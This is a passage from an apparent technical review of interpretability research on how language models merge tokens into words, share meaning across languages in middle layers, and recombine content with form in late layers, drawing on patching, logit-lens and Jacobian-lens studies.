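When a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", each token has its own position and vector. In a left-to-right model, earlier positions have no access to later ones, so the model can assemble the word only at the last token. Attention has to bring information about the first two tokens to that position.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that GPT-2's weights favour this transfer from the first layer on. They ran no text through the model. In GPT-2, a token's starting vector x is the sum of a vector e for the token and a vector p for its position. Apart from scaling factors, the score that sets how much attention the token at position i pays to an earlier token at position j is

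score(i, j) = x_i · W · x_j + b · x_j,

where the matrix W and the vector b are fixed for each attention head. Replacing each x with e + p and multiplying out gives six terms. One of them, e_i · W · e_j, depends only on which two tokens are involved and ignores where they stand, apart from the scaling.

Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. For the current token "iens", the earlier token with the highest score in two of the heads was "sap", which completes "sapiens". For "tarian" it was "Liber", and for "Jackson" one head ranked "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" at the top. They then measured how well each of the twelve heads ranks tokens that form a known pair with the current token above tokens that do not. The best head scored 0.88 and the worst 0.29, where 0.5 is chance, so only some heads give such pairs higher scores. The terms that depend only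 on position give higher scores to nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Together, the two kinds of term direct attention to a related token just before the current one rather than one several paragraphs back.

These results are hard to reconcile with a remark by Lad and colleagues that the first layer's output depends only on the current token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) also provides evidence against the remark, as it combined the outputs of several first-layer heads in the smallest GPT-2 and found hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. The remark may be more accurate for other models.

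Kaplan and colleagues examined what attention and the feed-forward layers produce in Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made nonwords by shuffling pieces between words while keeping beginnings first and endings last. A classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword by comparing the hidden state at its last piece with the most similar states in the training set. It could barely tell the two apart in the first few layers, but its accuracy reached 89 percent by layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61 percent. Since those pieces also often occur together in real words, familiar token sequences cannot account for the whole result.

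Next they split words that are normally a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", keeping up to 100 tokens of the original context. At each layer they looked for the vocabulary entry whose input embedding was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. By layer 15 the closest entry was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. When they instead introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the closest entry was still the correctly spelled word about 40 percent of the time.

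Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that have no token of their own. They took the hidden state at the word's last token, inserted it as a single vector into a prompt to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the word's original tokens. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model did so for 64 percent of words, although it had never received such vectors as input. No layer's state worked for 22.6 percent of words.

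Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which parts of the model merge tokens into words. They split single-token words in two and measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state for the intact word at layer 30, counting from zero. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" + "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" + "or".

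These two splits end in the same piece, so any difference must come from the piece before it. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output of layer 1 from the successful split and inserted it at the last piece of the failed one. The model then continued as it would after "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed run and the successful one. The same kind of change closed only about 6 percent in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is largely specific to building words.

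Other pairs shared the first piece and differed in the second, such as "folder" and "food", each split after "fo". Here patching the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, because attention brings nearly the same information from "fo" in both cases. Patching the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53 percent. The attention output contains a small signal that depends on the first piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the second piece to build most of the word.

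Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieval from an inner lexicon. For 85 percent of the words they examined, a feed-forward update promoted the full word before that word became readable in the hidden state. Busigin and Pinter dispute that this is a lookup. They multiplied the feed-forward output of layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4, and the resemblance to the intact word rose smoothly up to the normal factor of 1, then declined. An all-or-nothing lookup should have produced a jump. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues allow that a lexicon entry may combine several vectors from several layers.

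The two studies also report different depths, but they measure different things. Busigin and Pinter place the main step for two-piece words at layer 1, while Kaplan and colleagues get their best matches around layer 15. A state may contain enough information for later layers to finish building the word well before it resembles that word's input embedding. In Busigin and Pinter's tests on Llama 2 7B, patching the whole state at the last piece closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. In the longer words, the middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last.

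Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models that encode position by rotating their attention vectors (RoPE) needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. The models did not split this way by width, depth or parameter count. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a RoPE model can select the previous token in one step, while the other models must first identify that token. They have not tested this explanation. Their sample is also small, and the twelve existing models differ in other respects.

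Merging does not always succeed. If "advanced" is split into "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as for the intact word, including "technology". If it is split into "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, because they needed the intact word for comparison. A model may process rare words and technical terms, which it always receives in pieces, differently.

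Once a model has combined a word's tokens, the individual tokens become harder to detect. Busigin and Pinter summarise a 2024 study by Feucht, Atkinson, Wallace and Bau as finding that, in early layers, the state at the last token of a multi-token word "erases" information about the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues add that, in the same study, models kept information about previous tokens when the current word was a single token. The attention patterns in Kaplan and colleagues' own study are consistent with these findings. The last token of a word attends more than usual to the word's earlier tokens in layers 1 and 2, and less than usual in later layers.

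The pieces of a word can still be recovered after erasure. In the repetition test, the model wrote out "un", "h" and "appiness" from a single merged vector. A model that can identify the word can also reproduce the tokenizer's split, even if the state no longer stores the pieces in an easily readable form.

### What a merged word still carries

Detokenization is good evidence against a crude version of the argument from the loss, that a model trained only to predict tokens has no reason to represent anything else. Models form representations of whole words, presumably because knowing the whole word helps to predict what comes next. They could represent content for the same reason. But detokenization doesn't show that they represent content separately from wording, because a word is itself a choice of wording, and "kid" is informal English whether it is encoded as one token or two.

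The tests measure whether the model preserves the exact word. In Kaplan and colleagues' split-word experiment, a state counts as correct only if the closest vocabulary entry is the original word. If the state for a split "kids" had been closest to "children", suggesting that the model had kept the meaning but dropped the register, it would have counted as a failure. The high success rates therefore show that word choice is still present in the layers where the merging is complete. Busigin and Pinter's measure also rewards a close match to one exact word.

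These experiments also do not show whether register occupies its own part of the merged vector. The four-word model described earlier, with its unrelated directions, would pass all of them, since they check only whether the right word emerges. Patching does not help because it transfers whole words. When the model treats "error" as "poor", the meaning, spelling and part of speech all change together.

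Some early neurons are specific to one language. Elhage and colleagues found three that respond to the token "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. None responds to it in the other two languages or in English. These neurons distinguish more than the token, since English "die" is a verb and German "die" an article. But "die" is also the usual word for "the" in Afrikaans, so two of them respond separately to words with nearly the same meaning. Elhage and colleagues also found separate neurons for the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in web markup. Neurons that distinguish languages are not evidence of a shared component of meaning, though one could exist elsewhere in the same layer.

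Detokenization does remove some surface form. The results with typing errors show that a misspelled word often ends up near the correct one, and spelling is part of surface form. But this kind of form is limited, and a model can usually ignore it. Where the tokenizer splits a word is almost no help in predicting what the writer will put next, so a model loses little if the boundary fades. A model does need to keep track of register, because a writer who has used "kid" is more likely to use "dad" later on.

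## The middle layers: content shared across languages and formats

The early layers build a vector for a word such as "kid" that still identifies that exact word. If later layers separate meaning from form, they should derive from this vector something that other expressions of the same meaning share. Translation is useful for testing this because it changes nearly all of a text's surface form and keeps most of its content. The strongest evidence against claim 3, that trained models do not separate meaning from form, comes from experiments with translation, code and arithmetic.

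### Three phases in Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained mostly on English passes through English when it writes another language. They tested Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" for the model to translate into the Chinese word for "flower". For the Chinese tests, they picked 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could use the logit lens to measure the probability of each version at every layer.

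In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word received noticeable probability. The lens spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, although neither the prompt nor the expected answer contained English. The Chinese word overtook it later and spiked in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and in a fill-in-the-blank task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese version rose alongside the English one.

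Wendler and colleagues call the three phases input space, concept space and output space. In their view, the middle layers hold an abstract concept that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They reject the popular reading that the model translates the text into English and then works from the translation.

A toy calculation shows how that could work. Let c, e and z be perpendicular unit vectors for the concept of a flower, for English and for Chinese, and let the unembedding rows of the two words be c + e and c + z. A middle-layer state of 5c + e gives the English word a logit of 6 and the Chinese word a logit of 5, so under the logit lens the English word is about 2.7 times as likely as the Chinese one. If the last layers add 4z and leave the concept component at 5, the logits become 6 and 9, and the Chinese word is about 20 times as likely as the English one.

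The logit lens alone cannot confirm this interpretation, because a state that really was an internal translation would also resemble "flower". It also cannot show whether later layers use the information it reveals.

### Changing the language without the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied activation patching to a translation task in Llama 2 7B. In their example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", so the right answer is "libro". The destination prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt begins with five worked examples. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state after a chosen layer of the source run into the same place in the destination run. Because the prompts differ in both concept and output language, the answer shows which of the two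 the copied state contained. They repeated this at each layer for 200 pairs of prompts and found the following pattern.

| Layer of the moved state | Typical answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | destination | destination |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | destination | source |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | source | source |

The last token is an opening quotation mark, so its state starts with no information about either word, and attention has to bring that information from earlier positions. A state moved at layer 5 does not yet specify the language or the concept, so the remaining layers get both from the destination prompt. A state moved at layer 14 specifies Italian but not yet "book", so the remaining layers get "lemon" from the destination prompt and the model writes it in Italian, a language that appears nowhere in that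 prompt. By layer 20, the state specifies both Italian and "book".

Changing the concept while keeping the language requires patching at a different position. Dumas and colleagues replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese with high probability if the replacement began by layer 15. After that layer, the final position no longer attends to the word.

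Language and concept can therefore each change without the other, but this is partly because the model holds them at different positions. In layers 12 to 16, the output language is at the final position while the concept is still at the word's own position. Neither experiment shows how a single vector combines the two. The state at the word's position might hold a concept that any output language can use, or it might hold something like "German book", which the model converts with a procedure specific to German and Chinese.

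To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" over source prompts in five input languages. If each state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, the average is

z_book + (z_German + z_Dutch + z_Chinese + z_Spanish + z_Russian) / 5,

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are entangled, they argue, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot translate. In fact the averaged state made the correct Chinese word more probable than a single source state did. Averaging over different prompts in one fixed pair of languages brought no such gain. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the languages agree on the concept and their individual peculiarities cancel. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.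 Given an averaged state, models could also write a definition of the concept about as well as when they received the word itself.

A model could pass the averaging test with a separate entry for each language, provided that later layers read all the entries in the same way. Suppose each language has its own unrelated direction for "book", and later layers score the Chinese word by adding up the state's components along all five directions. A state from one language has a single component of 1, and the average has five components of 0.2, so both get a score of 1. The result still shows that later layers treat the five versions as interchangeable, which is a good part of what a shared concept means.

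Dumas and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts, and that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways. They did not test words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also note that a parallel study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order of events to the one in their translation task.

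### Translations, code and arithmetic

If a sentence and its translation have more similar hidden states than two random sentences, the two languages use related directions. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested for this with 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They measured the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token and subtracted the average for non-matching pairs. Raw similarity passed 0.8, and translations were clearly more alike than non-matching pairs, but only in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has a more balanced multilingual training mix.

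Models seem to lean towards the language that dominates their training. When Llama 3 read Chinese text from Wikipedia, its states from layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, middle-layer states for English text were closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM's states had no clear language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Its states for translations of the same text still converged, so a shared space does not require such a lean. Where the lean exists, it complicates any claim that content and form occupy perpendicular subspaces, because the shared content lies partly along a direction that also favours the words of one language.

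Wu and colleagues propose that the same space, which they call a semantic hub, serves other kinds of data. Python code, which has to follow a strict format, offers one test. In a call such as range(n), n is the argument that Python's definition of the function names "end". At the token before each of 540 arguments, Llama 2's representations in the early and middle layers were mostly closer to the argument's name than to the expression in the program, although the name usually appeared nowhere in the text. In the last layers, they were closer to the expression. At commas inside Python lists, the middle layers favoured the English word "and" over the number or string that came next. This is weaker evidence of shared meaning, since "and" often follows a comma in English lists.

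They also tried to use English words to change the program. They took the unembedding row for "start", subtracted the row for "end", and added the difference to the layer 17 state at the opening parenthesis of calls with one argument. At the best strength, 67 percent of 159 calls changed from range(n) to range(0, n). The added vector contained neither the digit 0 nor any Python syntax, so the later layers must have converted "start" into the format the program required.

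In arithmetic, "5+3" was most similar to "five plus three", which similar word vectors alone could explain. But it was also more similar to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value, and matching words cannot explain that. In another test, the model had to continue "4=1+". Wu and colleagues used vectors taken from English phrases to push the state from "three" towards "two". At the most effective strength, in over 90 percent of cases, the model wrote 2 and then added "+1", which kept the sum correct. They take the "+1" as a sign that the change reached the model's reasoning. It may be weaker evidence than that, because they changed the state only at the plus sign, and the model could then correct the sum by reading the 2 it had written.

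Their attempt to steer sentiment across languages was the least convincing of these interventions. They added the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" while Llama 3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts, and compared the effect with that of steering with Spanish or Chinese words. They describe the English words as similarly effective, but every shift in average sentiment was smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs, and the positive Chinese words made the Chinese texts slightly more negative.

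The hub appears to extend to images and sounds in models that accept them. In two vision-language models, the middle-layer representations of an image and its caption were more similar than those of an image and an unrelated caption, though less similar than those of a sentence and its translation. Wu and colleagues also edited the hidden states of an image in a model called Chameleon, replacing one colour with a vector derived from the English word for another. At the best layer, the model named the new colour in over 80 percent of cases. It still named the image's other colour correctly, so the edit had not simply made it output the inserted word every time.

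### Operation, operand and language

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The method divides the model's activity into features, which are directions with interpretable meanings, and traces how some features activate others as the model produces an answer. One case study gave the model the same prompt in three languages. The model used similar circuits for all three, according to Willison's blog summary (2025).

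A request for the opposite of "small" has three parts that an experimenter can change: the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language of the answer. If the parts are separate, replacing the antonym features with synonym features should produce another word for "small" in the language of the prompt, and replacing "small" with "hot" should produce "cold". The blogger ht0324, in a review of the study, reports that all three kinds of swap worked well. The review also reports that language-specific features were mostly near the input and output, while features shared across several languages were often in the middle layers. Haiku had more of these shared features than smaller models did.

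Changing each part of one request separately tests for a factored representation more directly than measuring similarity does. But according to the review, an intervention could need about four times the usual activation. A swap that needs this much activation shows that later layers can respond to the replaced part on its own, but it is weaker evidence of how cleanly the model separates the parts in normal use.

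### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer, which makes it unreliable far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drop that assumption and measure what each direction does to the output. Imagine nudging the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount. The final hidden state changes at that position and at later ones, and for small nudges the change is proportional to the nudge. The matrix of these proportions is the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

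J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onward.

They multiply a hidden state by J_ℓ, normalise the result, and apply the unembedding to get a score for each token. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because a direction may favour "spider" in a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. A direction that favours "spider" on average over a thousand prompts generally makes the model more likely to write the word, now or later.

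The lens was applied mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the top-ranked words were mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through, they were often recognisable concepts that persisted from one token to the next. After that, the lens showed the token the model was about to write.

In one demonstration, the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" across a range of middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. In another, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

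To check that the model uses such words, Gurnee and colleagues measured the state's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that each needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

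The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Across 16 such question types, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

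In an experiment on antonyms, the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the lens showed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". Replacing the two English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The English-leaning part of the state therefore helps determine the content of the Chinese answer, and changing that content did not change the output language.

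Gurnee and colleagues approximate each hidden state by a combination of at most about 25 lens directions, which never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation between states. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, they built a vector for that step without using the lens, then split it into the part along lens directions and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 percent of cases, although it typically made up only 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in only 6 percent when they also held the lens components fixed. A small component of the state can therefore carry the content that a model reasons with.

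These Claude models had training beyond next-token prediction, which might have caused the separation. But Gurnee and colleagues found the same structure in a model trained only on next-token prediction, and conclude that this training is enough to produce it. This finding may be their most important for claim 3.

They also describe several limits. The lens has one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that take more than one token to name. It returns a list of words without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense. The apparent lack of content in early layers may be a failure of the lens, because its average Jacobian has to span the many layers between there and the output. They also chose the boundary near 92 percent after seeing the data, and next-token predictions sometimes appear before it.

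A separate experiment that did not need the lens makes the lower boundary more credible. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two countries' input embeddings. In early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the depth, it lay close to one country or the other.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a way to identify phrases in hidden states, where the Jacobian lens shows only single tokens. It covers five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, which all have a similar middle band of layers. When the lens shows "black", the method has the model complete it into candidates such as "black hole", derives a vector for each candidate, and compares these vectors with the hidden state. The intended phrase ranked in the top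 ten for 36.6 percent of prompts, compared with 21.7 percent for an earlier method. This rose to 54.5 percent when the method started from a different token-level lens.

The method also detects differences in meaning when the wording is the same. When the same phrase occurred in a sarcastic conversation and a sincere one, "humour or irony" ranked much higher in the sarcastic one. This complements the translation results, in which the meaning stays the same while the wording changes.

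### Where the form goes

A model can share content across languages in its middle layers without discarding form there. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. They then swapped the lens direction for the language's name with the direction for another language's name, across the tokens of the accompanying question. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model labeled a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The results were similar across eight passages.

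The model therefore represents the language of a text in at least two ways. It uses one component to name the language and reason about it, while another representation, which the swap did not change, determines which language it writes in. Testing only the continuation might have led a researcher to conclude that the Spanish component had no function. Likewise, if removing that component stopped the model from answering questions about the language, this would not show that the model no longer represented the language at all.

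Line length behaves similarly. Given text with regular line breaks, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, although the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues report a related pattern for properties such as tense, register and dialect. They placed one of two questions before the same passage. One asked for the next word, which the model could get right only if it was sensitive to the property, and the other asked the model to name the property. The name appeared in the lens only for the second question, although the predicted next words fitted the property in every case. The model evidently used these aspects of form without representing them in a way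 the lens could read.

Conversely, the model can lose much of the content that the lens finds and still write well-formed text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was about to write. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, the most extensive removal reduced accuracy to near zero. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less. Where they changed, the model remained fluent but fell back on a generic continuation, for example by losing track of the historical setting of a speech. The model also became worse at translating and at writing sonnets, so the removal did not cleanly separate content from form.

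Most of this evidence concerns language, and some concerns format. Dumas and colleagues moved language between prompts with different content, but none of these experiments does the same with register. Language may be unusually easy to separate from content. A text in Spanish usually stays in Spanish, and almost any content can occur in it, so once the context has established the language, the two are nearly independent and additive logits lower the loss. Register is more closely tied to content, as in the example of the school notice and the teenager's diary, so a model that keeps "book" separate from German could still entangle "child" with formality.

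## The last layers: from content to an exact token

In the middle layers, a model can represent a meaning in a form shared by several languages, while other components of the hidden state encode language, register and layout. The model has to combine these to produce a token, because the unembedding scores every token from the final layer's hidden state at the current position. That vector must therefore contain whatever makes one token right and a near-synonym wrong.

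### One concept, four tokens

The concept of a young person can come out as "child", as "kid", as the German "Kind", or as "Child" with a capital letter. If each is a single token, each has its own row in the unembedding. Suppose the rows are sums of perpendicular unit vectors, with c for the concept, f for formality, g for German and u for an initial capital:

- child = c + f
- kid = c − f
- Kind = c + g + u
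- Child = c + f + u

The row for "Kind" includes u because German nouns always begin with a capital.

A hidden state of 5c gives all four tokens a logit of 5. Doubling it to 10c raises all four logits to 10, so the tokens remain equally likely. The concept component separates these tokens from "ticket" or "father", but making one of the four more likely than the rest requires the right amounts of f, g and u, as four contexts show.

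| Context | Last hidden state | child | kid | Kind | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A museum's printed terms | 5c + 2f − 2g − 2u | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A text message | 5c − 2f − 2g − 2u | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A heading on a price list | 5c + 2f − 2g + 2u | 7 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| The same terms in German | 5c + 4g + 2u | 5 | 5 | 11 | 7 |

In each context, the right token gets between 86 and 98 percent of the probability that the four share.

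This is the argument for claim 2, that producing exact tokens forces the last layers to recombine meaning and form. The last hidden state can still hold the two in separate components, as in the earlier two-word example, and the concept component is 5 throughout the table. The argument also does not establish which layers supply each component. A model could add f in layer 2 and carry it to the end, or add it in the last layer.

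A token's row cannot always be the sum of one concept and its form, because the same token can have unrelated uses. "Kind" is German for "child" and also the first word of the English "Kind regards", and a vocabulary that stores the string once has one row for both. Whether the text is the end of an English letter or a German sentence about a child, the last layers have to produce a state that gives this row the highest score.

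Training acts on the last hidden state through these rows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, show that the next-token loss is a special case of a contrastive loss. It pulls the state toward the row of the token that occurred and pushes it away from the others. The pull on the state is

w_next − Σ p(v) · w_v, summed over all tokens v,

which is the row of the token that occurred minus the average row, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the next token was "kid" and the model gave each of the four tokens a quarter. The pull is then −1.25f − 0.25g − 0.5u. The concept has cancelled out, because all four tokens share it. Once the model is sure of the content, what remains of the training signal on this state concerns form alone. If "ticket" still had some probability, c would reappear in the pull in proportion to it.

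### Where the conversion happens

The logit lens is unreliable far from the output. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used a trained lens instead. For each layer it first corrects the hidden state h to

h′ = (I + A) · h + b,

and then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding. With A and b at zero, this is the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues fitted A and b at every layer so that the lens's probabilities matched the model's final ones. They used 226 million tokens of text and eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

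They then studied the matrices themselves, taking the directions that A changes most to show where the hidden state holds information about the next token. They compared the space those directions span at each layer with that at the next. From the first layer to the last, the similarity rises, stays roughly level and then falls. The two bends in this curve divide the network into three phases, which cover on average 19.8, 59.0 and 21.2 percent of its depth, with a spread of about 7 to 12 percentage points.

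In the last phase, the layers make much larger updates, up to ten times the earlier size, and in seven of the eight models they concentrate them on fewer directions. Feed-forward layers contribute more than attention. The logit lens also starts to work here, and its top prediction agrees with the final token in 30 to 50 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 10 percent in the middle phase. In roughly these layers, Lad and colleagues found most of the neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens.

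The final phase hardly grows when a model gets deeper. For every ten extra layers, it gains none in the Qwen2.5 models and about one in the OLMo2 models, while the middle phase gains about nine and six, respectively. Turning a prediction into an exact token seems to take a nearly fixed number of layers. That makes sense if the task depends mostly on the vocabulary, which does not have to grow with depth. Lombardo and colleagues think the extra layers mainly help the model choose between candidate tokens. But their lens can show only tokens, so work on a shared concept would also look like a choice between tokens.

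The three phases are partly produced by the method, which places one bend in each half of the network and would therefore find three phases in any curve that rises and falls smoothly. The fall in similarity near the output may also mean less than it appears to. Little correction remains to be made there, so A should be small, and its leading directions could easily change from layer to layer. Such changes would lower the similarity score, which ignores A's size. However, the size of the updates and the success of the logit lens, which do not depend on A, also point to a change late in the network. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

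Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, did intervene. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters simple calendar problems, such as which month comes two months after January. There were 144 combinations of month and interval. They made two kinds of edit, one layer at a time:

- **Editing the input.** They took the average hidden state at the token "February", subtracted the average at "January", and added the difference to the state at "January" in the prompt.
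- **Editing the final position.** They took the average final state over prompts that the model answered with "April", subtracted the average for "March", and added the difference to the state at the last token of the prompt.

They measured how far each edit moved the logits from the old answer toward the new one. Editing the input had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then there was a sharp switch and editing the final position had more effect. Editing the interval instead of the month gave the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on the edited word and the answer both being months. It also appeared in problems about days of the week and hours on a clock, and the switch came at nearly the same depth in all three tasks.

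By the switch, attention has apparently moved the information needed for the answer to the final position, so changing the source no longer affects the answer. In Dumas and colleagues' translation task, replacing the source word's state also stopped having an effect about halfway through the network. Before the switch, editing the final position has little effect, either because the averages for "March" and "April" barely differ there yet or because later layers overwrite the edit.

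Haim and McNamee also tested the direction and length of a state separately. Changing only the direction at the final position still steered the answer in the late layers, while changing only the length had almost no effect in any layer. One reason is that changing a state's length doesn't change how the unembedding ranks the tokens. If the state for the museum's terms doubles in length, its logits go from 7, 3, 1 and 5 to 14, 6, 2 and 10, which raises the probability of "child" without changing the order of the tokens. Many models also normalise the state just before the unembedding, which removes most differences in length. The architecture therefore largely guarantees this result at the last layer.

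In the early layers, the angle between two states at different tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text was unrelated to how similar their next-token predictions were. A clear relationship appeared at about the depth of the switch. In late layers, states with similar next-token predictions pointed in similar directions.

These experiments establish when the answer arrives at the final position, but they can't show whether the model determines the content before the wording, because the month of April and the token "April" always change together. Testing this requires varying the two separately, for example by using the same answer in different languages.

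### Changing the language late

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested how late layers select a language. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained substitute for a model's feed-forward layers, made up of features that each read the hidden state at one layer and write to that layer and later ones. The researchers trained 12-layer models with about 177 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 percent of the text.

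In the middle layers, the most active features responded to several languages, while early and late features were more often specific to one. A model trained with no English at all showed the same pattern, as did Llama 3.2 1B, from another developer. Models with only four layers did not. In the last layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a small set of features that were active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in their language.

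They switched off these features for one language and added those for another, using the strengths they had recorded on a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but they usually had to change more features or try different strengths to make it the top prediction. Their conclusion that such interventions can "reliably shift" the output language is therefore slightly overstated.

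The four-token example suggests one way a swap might fall short. An exact token depends on several aspects of form, and the swap may change only one of them. If an experimenter removes the German component from 5c + 4g + 2u, the state becomes 5c + 2u, and "Kind" and "Child" tie at 7. If the experimenter also adds the −2g that marks English in the table, "Child" wins. But in the middle of an English sentence the right token is "child", so the edit has corrected the language but kept the capital from German spelling.

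Harrasse and colleagues also found that the late language features get much of their input directly from features in early layers and from the token embeddings. The last layers therefore apply information about language that has been available almost from the start, and the middle layers do not have to work it out again. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features in the late layers changed most, which is further evidence that much of the language-specific processing happens there.

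These are small models, and a transcoder only approximates the network it replaces. But Dumas and colleagues moved whole hidden states in much larger models and also found that language is a component that later layers can combine with different content.

### What happens to the meaning of the sentence

The last hidden state is used only to predict the next token. Later positions can also attend to states in the middle layers, so a model can lower its loss by keeping information there that will help ten words later. After the last attention layer, that information can no longer reach later positions, so keeping it in the final state lowers the loss only if it helps predict the next token.

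This would explain a common finding about sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that stand for a whole text in search or classification. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the last layer gives the best embeddings, as practitioners often assume. On nearly all of the 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks, some earlier layer did better. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. This was true of standard language models, Mamba (which has no attention layers) and BERT (which predicts missing words using the text on both sides), all of which learned by predicting exact tokens.

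Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training task. This could mean that the layer has lost content, or that it still has the content alongside strong components for wording that make comparisons between whole vectors unreliable. Their scores cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

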